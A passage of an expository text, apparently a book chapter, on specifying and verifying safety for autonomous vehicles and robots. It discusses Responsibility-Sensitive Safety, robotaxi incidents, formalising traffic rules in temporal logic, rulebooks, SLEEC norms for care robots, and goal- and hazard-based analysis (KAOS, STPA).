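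Hasuo noted in 2022 that proofs of such rules were still mostly done by hand, which risked human error. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no collisions occur in the direction of travel. It also compiled the model into Python code for testing in simulation, where monitors measured how far the simulated cars agreed with the model.

### Putting a supervisor around a learned driver

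A modern car's planner may contain neural networks and optimisation routines too complicated to verify. Hasuo describes how RSS can be used without verifying them, through the simplex architecture. An advanced controller drives the car most of the time, optimising for comfort and progress as well as safety. A decision module monitors the safe distances. When one is about to be violated, the module switches control to a much simpler baseline controller, which carries out the proper response. Engineers need to verify only the decision module and the baseline controller, so the advanced controller can be a black box.

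Hasuo also describes two uses that don't involve controlling the car. After a crash, investigators can check which driver broke the rules, and engineers can score a recorded journey by how much margin the car kept above each safe distance. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye adapted the model to driver assistance, so that a car would brake early when its human driver had come too close.

The supervisor protects the car only in situations for which someone has written and proved a rule. Each rule covers a particular scenario, such as two cars in one lane or a car cutting in, and Hasuo calls the number of scenarios "huge". In other situations, the car relies on the advanced controller without that protection. Hasuo considers this an acceptable compromise because a proved rule stays proved and the collection can only grow.

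### Blame and harm

A robotaxi can comply with RSS and still be in a crash that hurts people. Suppose it follows at the required 41.8-metre gap, and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. In the worst case, the robotaxi hits that car at about 42 km/h. Under RSS the robotaxi is not responsible, because it kept the required distance and braked as required.

The property also benefits manufacturers. Hasuo writes that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the RSS principles, and he presents this as an answer to the unlimited liability that deters companies from selling automated cars. A definition of safety that limits manufacturers' liability deserves some suspicion, especially when a manufacturer proposes it.

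Defenders of RSS can reply that no car can avoid every crash, so people have to accept a weaker property. They can also point to the fifth rule, which requires the car to prevent crashes that would have been somebody else's fault. If everyone on the road followed the rules, there would be no accidents. These are good reasons to weaken G ¬collision, but they don't determine how far to weaken it.

It may help to state the property without assigning blame. The proof establishes a property of the form A → G ¬collision, where A lists what other road users are assumed not to do. This property does not cover cases where A is false, so it does not excuse the car in them. Developers can add a further property for those cases, for example that the car must still brake as hard as it can when the driver in front does something A rules out.

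### Who sets the numbers

The content of A depends largely on its numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these numbers, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. They add that the values could differ between robots and people and between dry and icy roads. Hasuo quotes one published set, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s². At 30 metres per second, these values require a gap of about 70 metres.

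The industry's main response to the worry about parameters is IEEE 2846, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2022. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the assumptions that any safety model for automated driving must consider about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. A company that follows the standard must state its assumptions, so a regulator or a rival can challenge them. But the standard does not set their values, so two companies can follow it and still keep very different distances from the vehicle ahead.

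Perception errors also weaken the guarantee, because the formula uses the true gap and speeds, while the car has only measurements. In the worked example, if the car overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 2 metres per second, the required gap is 7.75 metres too short. If it fails to detect the car ahead, it applies no required gap at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems for every object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate them. This depends on the systems failing independently, but heavy rain or an unusual object could make them fail together. Hasuo cites later work on making the rules tolerate measurement errors.

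### Reaching the destination

A parked car is safe but useless, like the robot that never leaves its charging point. RSS partly addresses this with parameters chosen to let traffic flow, but its original rules don't guarantee that the car reaches its destination. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car that must change lanes to stop at a given point on the shoulder of a road. If the car only brakes when another vehicle comes too close, it may avoid every collision but drive past that point.

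Hasuo and colleagues extended the model to cover goals, and called the result goal-aware RSS. As *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains, its basic statement has four parts:

{A} α {B} : S

If condition A is true when the car begins manoeuvre α, the manoeuvre finishes with B true, and S is true throughout. B can be the goal, such as being stopped at the chosen place, and S can be that the car keeps safe distances.

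To work out when the car can safely reach the shoulder, engineers split the journey into stages and work backwards. The last stage is stopping at the target. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 m/s² must already be on the shoulder 50 metres before that point. This requirement becomes part of the goal of the previous stage, the lane change, and engineers repeat the process back to the start. The result is a condition the car can check before committing to the manoeuvre. If the condition is true and other drivers behave as assumed, the car will reach the shoulder and keep a safe distance from other vehicles throughout.

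Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, developed a logic for systems that fall back from one controller to another and applied it to the same pull-over task. This extension answers the objection for any journey that begins in a state where the condition is true. Somebody still has to choose the goal, and stopping at the side of the road is not always a good one.

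### Tempe and San Francisco

Failures of real robotaxis show what designers leave out when they decide how a car should behave. None of the systems described below is known to have been formally verified, so their failures are evidence about specifications, perception and human error rather than about flawed proofs.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. According to Fortune (2019), the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

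Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from how it classified the object. Streetsblog SF (2019), reporting investigators' findings, said the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the crash.

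Even then the car did not brake at once. Dent, in Engadget, describes a deliberate one-second delay, meant to give the car time to calculate another path or the safety driver time to take over. That left a fifth of a second for braking. The RSS formula would count this delay as part of the reaction time, and at 40 miles per hour it adds about 18 metres to the distance a car needs.

Uber missed the requirement that the car avoid people in the road wherever they cross. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the design relied on the domain assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks, which is plainly false. A definition of safety based only on right of way might have counted the car's behavior as safe. The third and fifth RSS rules are meant to prevent that conclusion, but they help only if the car predicts that the person may step into its lane.

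In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, so the specification was not the whole cause.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall report that November, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was designed to move out of traffic rather than stay where it was.

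Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The missing requirement was that the car must not move while someone may be underneath it. The car's perception system also failed to locate the woman. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still in that situation.

None of the properties discussed so far would have covered the dragging. Hasuo's theorem about following distance concerns a drive that ends when the car stops or collides. A run violates G ¬collision once the car collides, whatever happens afterward, so the formula does not distinguish a car that hits someone and stops from one that hits someone and drives on. Developers who want the car to behave well after a crash need a separate property, such as G(person_may_be_under_car → ¬moving).

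### School buses, police officers and floods

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the cars were also designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could therefore classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

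Waiting and moving out of the way are each reasonable alone, but there was no adequate rule for which should take priority. The feature for moving out of the way had been present for some time, but it began causing this problem only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' intentions. A verification team that had checked the waiting rule against the old predictions would have had to check it again. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. In November it updated the affected cars so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over waiting, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles.

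Two months after the update, a Waymo car passed a bus for a different reason. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

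In Austin, the car would have broken the law even if its waiting rule had been perfectly specified, because the condition that triggers the rule depended on what a person in another state believed. A proof that the car never passes a bus whose signals it has registered as active would still have been true.

It is not yet clear how much of the remaining trouble comes from the rules. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

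A crash on 8 May 2026 involved a simpler omission. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, summarises Waymo's filing. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer from view, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer.

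Waymo has not published its rules for such intersections, but two candidate properties show what may have been missing:

G(stop_signal_seen → stopped)

G(stop_signal_seen → (stopped W go_signal_seen))

The first requires the car to be stationary only while it can see the signal. The second requires it to stay stationary until it sees a signal to go, which is how a human driver understands an officer's raised hand. The second is closer to what people want, but it would strand the car if the officer left without signalling it to go. Developers would have to add an exception for when the officer has left, and the car would then have to distinguish an officer who has left from one hidden behind a lorry.

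Other filings do not distinguish a bad driving rule from a failure of perception. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Waymo updated the software in June to address both. AutoSpies counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo issued a second recall over closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

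A self-driving car can detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. It was required to stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. Waymo could then assume that its cars would not meet such water, but that assumption is only as reliable as the forecasts and maps.

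## Laws, norms and requirements that conflict

Waymo's cars drove past school buses partly because two sensible rules, to wait for a bus and to keep out of its way, required different actions. Developers who choose properties one at a time can easily produce such pairs. Suppose a lorry breaks down on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A self-driving car stops behind it and other cars queue behind the self-driving car, which can now get past the lorry only by crossing the line. Its developers have written two properties:

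G ¬over_line

G(blocked → F ¬blocked)

If the lorry never moves, the car violates the second property by waiting and the first by passing. The developers could still get a proof by assuming that every stopped lorry eventually moves, but the case that worries them is a lorry that doesn't.

A tool can find some of these conflicts. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each traffic rule into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, and running the automata in parallel to look for rules that conflict. Somebody then has to decide which rule takes priority.

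### From statute to formula

German law requires an overtaking driver not to endanger anyone behind her when she moves left, to return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and not to obstruct the driver she has passed. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, put these duties into linear temporal logic. They found it easier to give each sentence its logical form, which they call codification, than to define the terms inside it, the step they call concretisation. Their formulas, with some names changed, are:

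G(begin_overtaking → safe_gap_behind)

G(merging ↔ safe_to_return)

G(finish_overtaking → safe_gap_behind)

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". The statute uses two different words, "endanger" and "obstruct", but the researchers translated both as safe_gap_behind. They based this reading on legal commentaries and court decisions, including a 1954 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. They cite the ruling for the point that an overtaking driver may make the car behind slow down, provided that car can do so safely.

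When Rizaldi and colleagues tested the formulas on a simulated manoeuvre, the middle one failed. It requires the car to start merging in the same state in which merging becomes safe, and the simulated car did not. The researchers replaced ↔ with →, and the manoeuvre passed. The weaker formula requires only that the car merge safely if it merges at all. It drops the requirement to merge "as soon as possible", so a car that stayed in the left lane indefinitely would satisfy it. The researchers suggest that a logic with real-time deadlines would help, but somebody would have to choose the number of seconds.

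*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar rule from the British Highway Code, which instructs drivers to return to the left promptly after overtaking, without cutting in. A new driver learns what this means by practising with an instructor, who can correct her mistakes.

### A sufficient distance

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their traffic laws, requires drivers to keep a sufficient distance from the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision if it brakes suddenly. It does not state the distance. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, describe four steps from a phrase like this to a formula:

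1. Collect the legal sources, including treaties, national law, court decisions and lawyers' advice.
2. Restate the rule more exactly in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it. In this case, the car must keep far enough back to avoid a collision even if vehicles ahead stop suddenly, and if another vehicle cuts in, the car must restore the gap within a fixed time.
3. Define the conditions that the rule mentions, such as two vehicles being in the same lane.
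4. Combine the conditions in temporal logic.

Slightly simplified, the result is:

G((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬recent_cut_in) → safe_distance)

The condition recent_cut_in stays true for three seconds after another vehicle starts to cut in. Safe_distance is true when the gap exceeds a minimum, calculated with the formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety except that the car does not accelerate during its reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues list the braking rates and reaction time as "user-defined parameters" and use 10 m/s² for the car's own braking, 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle in front, and 0.3 seconds for the reaction time. For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), these values give a minimum gap of about 11 metres. The settings worked through earlier give 42 to 139 metres at the same speed.

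Assuming that an autonomous car reacts instantly gives an even stranger result. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) makes this assumption, so when two cars have the same speed and brake equally hard, it counts any gap above zero as safe, even a centimetre. The 2017 work on overtaking allowed for a reaction time, set at one second in its example, which requires a gap of 30 metres under the same conditions. The reasoning in both cases passed checking in the same theorem prover, Isabelle.

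The Convention states the purpose of the distance, and courts settle what some of the disputed words mean. The distance depends on the road surface and the speeds of both cars, so the German sources that the overtaking team consulted give no fixed value, and whoever writes the formula chooses the numbers.

Maierhofer and colleagues then checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly on German motorways. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed rule, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The distance formula assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is faster than human drivers can react, so it required a shorter distance than they need. Over a third still broke it. Either many German drivers follow too closely or the formula does not match what German law requires. The recordings cannot show which explanation is correct, though a court could decide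 what the law requires.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) extends this work to dual carriageways, and *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extends it to intersections with traffic lights, with signs, and with neither.

### Prakken's objection

Henry Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law, doubts that obeying formalised rules is the right aim. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), he argues that an autonomous system's behaviour should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed". In one of his examples, which is almost the same as the lorry case, a driver changes lanes to pass a stationary vehicle where this is forbidden but no traffic is approaching. This is illegal but socially acceptable, and Prakken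 thinks that social conventions, people's goals and common sense should sometimes override a legal rule.

The law itself also creates a difficulty. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or impede traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and it creates an unwritten exception to specific rules whenever obeying them would cause danger or impede traffic. So a Dutch car waiting behind the lorry might be breaking the law, depending on how long a queue must be to count as impeding traffic. Police in California stopped a Google car for holding up a long line of traffic at 24 mph. For safety, Google had limited its cars to 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit.

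Defenders of formalisation reply that traffic law is more precise than most law, as Prakken himself points out, and that it already ranks many of its own rules. Dutch law, for example, sets an order that a programmer can copy directly: a police officer's instructions take priority over signs and rules, traffic lights over signs about giving way, temporary signs over permanent ones, and all signs over general rules.

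Maierhofer and colleagues add that traffic laws are imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas an autonomous car records what happens around it and can apply an exact rule. This is a good reason to have exact rules, but it doesn't show whether the rule should require 11 metres or 30.

Developers can also write exceptions into the formula. One German motorway rule forbids a car to go faster than traffic in the lane to its left, unless that lane is congested and the car is going only slightly faster. The researchers define "slightly" as less than 5.55 metres per second (20 km/h). *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, cites work on checking compliance with formalised exceptions. But Article 5 also covers exceptions that nobody thought to include in the formula.

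Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a vehicle proved always to satisfy the formalised rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. But under Dutch law, a car could obey every specific rule and still violate Article 5, which prohibits causing danger. The proof would protect the car's manufacturer from liability only if the formalised rules also captured "danger", which nobody has completely defined.

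### Rules in order of priority

Rulebooks are designed for situations in which a car has to break a rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance and higher scores mean worse violations.

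The car uses the scores to decide what to do when it can't comply. An LTL formula for a speed limit is false whether a car exceeds the limit for one second or for an hour. A rulebook can score the time spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x scores better. When the rules are ranked in a single order, with no two sharing a place, this works like sorting words in a dictionary, because a lower rule matters only if the outcomes tie on every rule above it.

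For the lorry, suppose the car can either wait ten minutes for a tow truck or spend four seconds on the wrong side of the line:

| Rule | Score | Wait | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | energy transferred to people | 0 | 0 |
| Stay behind the solid line | seconds over the line | 0 | 4 |
| Make progress | seconds stuck | 600 | 0 |

With the rules in this order, the two manoeuvres tie on the collision rule and waiting does better on the solid-line rule, so the car waits, even if the tow truck is ten hours away. If the developers swap the last two rules, the car crosses. If crossing would injure someone in a crash with an oncoming van, the car waits under either order, because the collision rule comes first.

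Developers can also leave the last two rules unranked. Neither manoeuvre is then better than the other, so the planning software may choose either. Or they can give the two rules equal rank and combine their scores, for example by adding the seconds over the line to 0.05 times the seconds stuck. Each second of breaking the law then counts as much as 20 seconds of holding people up. Crossing scores 4 and waiting scores 30, so the car crosses, but it would wait if the delay were under 80 seconds.

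Censi and colleagues showed a similar reversal when nuTonomy's planner had to steer a car past a stationary vehicle. When staying in lane had priority over leaving enough clearance, the car squeezed past within its lane. When they swapped the priorities, it crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

In a second test, two vehicles suddenly appeared in the planner's model of the road, about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more distance to brake and so a slower impact. When the researchers gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way there, at a higher speed. They offer this ordering as their version of Responsibility-Sensitive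 Safety.

Rulebooks also change the property to verify. A team could try to prove that the planner never chooses a manoeuvre when a strictly better one is available, instead of proving that the car never crosses the solid line. Proving this about the planner would not show which ranking people want, because the property could hold whether the rulebook ranks not crossing the line above or below making progress.

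### Weakening requirements by degrees

Ranking is less useful when two requirements both matter and each can be partly met. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that helps a person with memory loss at home. The robot should move slowly because the person wanders unpredictably, but it should also respond quickly. The researchers combined six speed limits with ten time limits to get 60 specifications, from the strictest (the lowest speed limit and shortest time limit) to the most lenient.

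For each specification, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability that the robot completes its task from the worst starting position, assuming it always makes the best possible move. If this probability is low, no control program could guarantee a higher one in that model. The designer sets an acceptable probability and looks for the strictest specifications that reach it. There may be several, such as one with a lower speed limit and another with a shorter wait, and the calculation does not determine which would be better for the person.

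### Rules from nurses and lawyers

SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, let non-technical experts contribute more directly to a system's requirements. A nurse, for example, may know exactly when a care robot should break a confidence but be unable to express this as a formula or a violation score. Experts like her supply the rules in something close to ordinary English, and engineers translate them into logic. Each rule has a default response and may have "unless" clauses for exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) covers how to compile such rules and reason about them. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that robots used in emergencies should be designed with these norms from the start, rather than have them added later.

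Suppose the staff of a care home write this rule for a robot that gives out medicine:

*When a resident misses a dose, tell the nurse within an hour, unless the resident has asked for privacy, in which case remind the resident, unless missing the dose is dangerous, in which case tell the nurse at once.*

The second "unless" is ambiguous. If it applies only to the privacy exception, then after a dangerous missed dose, the nurse hears at once about a resident who has asked for privacy but may not hear for an hour about one who hasn't. The staff surely meant it to apply to the whole rule. In logic, their intended version is:

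G((missed ∧ dangerous) → tell_nurse_now)

G((missed ∧ ¬dangerous ∧ private) → remind_resident)

G((missed ∧ ¬dangerous ∧ ¬private) → tell_nurse_within_hour)

Once the rules are in logic, a program can check them for several kinds of problem:

- **Conflict.** The home's lawyer adds that the robot must never share health information about a resident who has asked for privacy. If such a resident misses a dangerous dose, the robot cannot obey both rules.
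- **Redundancy.** A doctor adds that the robot must tell the nurse within an hour about any missed heart medicine. If the home already classes every heart medicine as dangerous to miss, the new rule changes nothing.
- **Insufficiency.** The nurses worry that a resident could miss a dangerous dose and nobody would come. The robot can obey every rule while the only nurse on duty is busy with another emergency, so the rules do not prevent this. The staff could add a rule to call a second person if the nurse does not reply.

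The check for insufficiency works only for worries that somebody has described. If nobody had thought of a busy nurse or an unanswered message, the program would have had nothing to check. The program also can't resolve the conflict over privacy. It can show the lawyer and the nurse a situation in which their rules clash, but they have to agree on an exception themselves, preferably after asking some residents.

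### Who should decide

Censi and colleagues argue that the most important priorities, the rules and rankings concerning safety and liability, should come from national or global regulations after an informed public debate, rather than from engineers. They argue that manufacturers can decide the rest.

Rulebooks make this division of labour practical. A regulator could publish a partial rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above both respecting the solid line and making progress, but doesn't rank those two against each other. A manufacturer could then rank the unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference the original rulebook established. Adding a rule at the top could reverse one, so manufacturers may not do that.

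Regulators would have many rules to rank. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 in 2019, and the researchers estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". For now, companies make these decisions themselves, as Waymo did with its school bus rules.

Leaving the choice to regulators also assumes that they can speak for everyone affected. Leahy and colleagues point out that a deployed autonomous system has many new stakeholders, from users to bystanders, and call for standards on how to specify ethical, legal and social expectations. Consulting stakeholders directly is feasible in a care home but much harder on a public road. If most of those consulted are drivers, they may prefer a ranking that saves them time but puts pedestrians at greater risk.

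Another option, suggested by Censi and colleagues, is to learn thresholds such as the clearance around obstacles from data on how people drive, so that cars fit in with local habits. Cars could learn unsafe habits this way, since data from German motorways would include the following distances of the 37% of drivers who failed the safe-distance rule. The researchers limit this risk by giving safety rules priority over learned ones.

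The case for regulation is strongest where a ranking of requirements moves risk onto strangers, as in the choice between a slower crash and one in which the vehicle is not at fault. A manufacturer has a financial interest in avoiding blame, and the people in the other vehicle have no say in what it sells. The case is weaker for a resident's privacy, because the resident is the person most affected and can be asked. In both cases engineers will still have to turn words such as "at once" into a number of seconds, and others can object to that number only if the engineers publish it.

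## Deriving properties from goals and hazards

A program could check the care home's rules only for dangers that somebody had already described, such as a nurse being too busy to answer. Safety engineers have developed systematic methods for identifying such dangers. In some, they start from what people want and look for anything that would prevent it. In others, they go through a design's commands or components one at a time and ask how each could lead to harm.

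### Goals and obstacles

*From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) describes KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), a method in which a goal is something that the software and its environment should achieve together. Analysts find their first goals in documents that describe the planned system. For each goal, they ask why people want it, which leads to broader goals, and how the system could achieve it, which leads to narrower ones. They stop when they can assign each of the narrowest goals to a single person, device or program. In Zave and Jackson's relation, K, S ⊢ R, the goals assigned to the software make up S, and those assigned to the people and devices around it become part of K.

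The corridor robot's developers started with a narrow goal: the robot should command a stop when it detects a person. An analyst who asks why they want this learns that the robot should not hit anyone. Asking why again gives a broader goal, that nobody on the ward should come to harm because of the robot. If she then asks how to achieve that broader goal, she arrives back at not hitting people, but also at keeping out of a resuscitation team's way, which the original proof did not cover.

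Van Lamsweerde and Letier's own example is a nuclear power plant that must inject extra coolant if it loses some. The software can't observe a loss of coolant directly. So they have it inject when the water pressure is low, and assume that low pressure and loss of coolant always go together. The plant's description also forbids injection during normal start-up and cool-down, when the pressure may be low for harmless reasons. They resolve this conflict by adding an exception:

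G(injection_on ↔ (pressure_low ∧ ¬starting_up ∧ ¬cooling_down))

The software cannot tell whether the plant is starting up or cooling down, so an operator has two buttons, one to block injection when start-up or cool-down begins and one to restore it afterwards. The plant's safety depends partly on the operator pressing them at the right times.

The next step is to look for obstacles. An obstacle O to a goal g is a condition that would defeat the goal and that nothing known about the environment rules out:

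K, O ⊢ ¬g

K ⊬ ¬O

The simplest way to find obstacles is to negate each goal or assumption and ask what could make the negation true. Negating the assumption about the "block" button gives the case where an operator presses it while the plant is running normally, which would disable injection when the plant might need it. The plant can't be starting up or cooling down when the pressure is above a certain level, so Van Lamsweerde and Letier have the software ignore the button above that level. The software also restores injection automatically when the pressure rises past that level, in case the operator forgets to. Both repairs change the property a verification team would check.

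For the corridor robot, negating the assumption that the detector notices everyone gives

F(person_present ∧ ¬person_detected)

An analyst would then ask how this could happen. If she thinks of a patient lying below the sensor's beam, the developers can add a lower sensor, or a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. But to think of that case, she has to know that patients sometimes end up on the floor. Van Lamsweerde and Letier have a formal test for whether a set of obstacles is complete, but they acknowledge that its result depends on which facts about the environment the analysts know.

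### Commands that cause harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the commands that a system gives. Accidents can happen when every component works as designed, because a command that is safe at one moment can be dangerous at another. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, no command is unsafe in itself, only in a particular context. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) sets out four steps:

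1. List the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. Find the contexts in which each command could cause a hazard.
4. Work out how those situations could arise.

For the corridor robot, the losses might be an injury to someone in the corridor and harm to a patient whose emergency care arrives late. The corresponding hazards are a robot that drives at someone and a robot that stands in a resuscitation team's way. In the control structure, a program sends the stop command to the wheels and receives reports from the person detector. Suppose it also receives emergency calls from the hospital's alarm system. The third step then puts six questions to the stop command:

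| What if the stop command … | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| is missing? | The robot drives into someone. |
| comes when it shouldn't? | The robot stops in front of a resuscitation team. |
| comes too late? | The robot is already too close to stop in time. |
| comes too early? | The robot stops for someone far away while it is still in a doorway, and blocks the door. |
| ends too soon? | The robot moves off while the person is still in front of it. |
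| lasts too long? | The person leaves, but the robot stays and blocks the corridor. |

Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, give rules for turning the answers into LTL. The analyst describes each context by the values of variables that the controlling program keeps track of. The corridor robot needs two of these, person_detected and on_emergency_route, which is true when the robot is on the route of a team responding to a call:

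| Context | Could stopping cause harm? | Could driving on cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detected, no emergency | no | no |
| Nobody detected, on emergency route | yes | no |
| Person detected, no emergency | no | yes |
| Person detected, on emergency route | yes | yes |

The analysis yields at least two properties that the original proof lacked:

G((on_emergency_route ∧ ¬person_detected) → ¬stop_commanded)

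G((person_detected ∧ stop_commanded) → X(¬stop_commanded → ¬person_detected))

The first property forbids the robot from stopping on a resuscitation team's route unless someone is in front of it. The original formula allowed it to stop anywhere. The second property requires that once the robot commands a stop for someone, it keeps commanding the stop for as long as it detects them. The original formula allowed it to creep towards a patient between brief stop commands.

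The last row of the table describes a conflict. If someone steps in front of the robot on an emergency route, stopping and driving on could both cause harm, so no rule about the stop command alone can make the robot safe. The designers need a new command, such as one to pull in against the wall, or a rule that the robot must leave the route as soon as the alarm sounds. Petzold and von Hanxleden also generate a control program from their formulas, and assume analysts have already resolved any such conflicts.

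Translating the answers into logic requires interpretation. Suppose a missing stop command is dangerous while a person is in front of the robot. The property could require the robot to send the command in every state until the person leaves, or only once before then. Petzold and von Hanxleden argue for the second reading, because the first also rules out commands that come late or end early, which STPA treats separately. However, their formula for a missing braking command in a cruise-control example uses the first reading.

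They also reject an earlier published rule for commands that come too late:

G((context → command) ∧ ¬(context U command))

This formula requires the command whenever the context is true. But when both are true, "context U command" is also true, which makes the formula false. So only a run in which the context never occurs can satisfy it. For example, a corridor robot that never detected anyone would satisfy it. Petzold and von Hanxleden's replacement requires the command in the first state of each period in which the context is true.

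The generated formulas, like the original proof, refer to the robot's information rather than to the world. STPA addresses this difference in its fourth step, which covers why a program might give an unsafe command and why the machine might fail to carry out a safe one. But the translation rules use only the results of the third step. A team that verified only the generated formulas would leave out the missed patient and the failed brakes, even if its analysts had found both.

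STPA also focuses more on what a system must avoid than on what it must do. Petzold and von Hanxleden therefore add "desired control actions". Their cruise controller, for example, must accelerate when the car is below its chosen speed and has enough space ahead. A hospital could require its robot to set off when a delivery is waiting and the corridor is clear.

### Guide words

Guide-word analysis applies a short list of words to each element of a design. One version, SHARD, uses *omission*, *commission*, *early*, *late* and *value*. An analyst could apply them to the message that tells the robot how far away the nearest person is:

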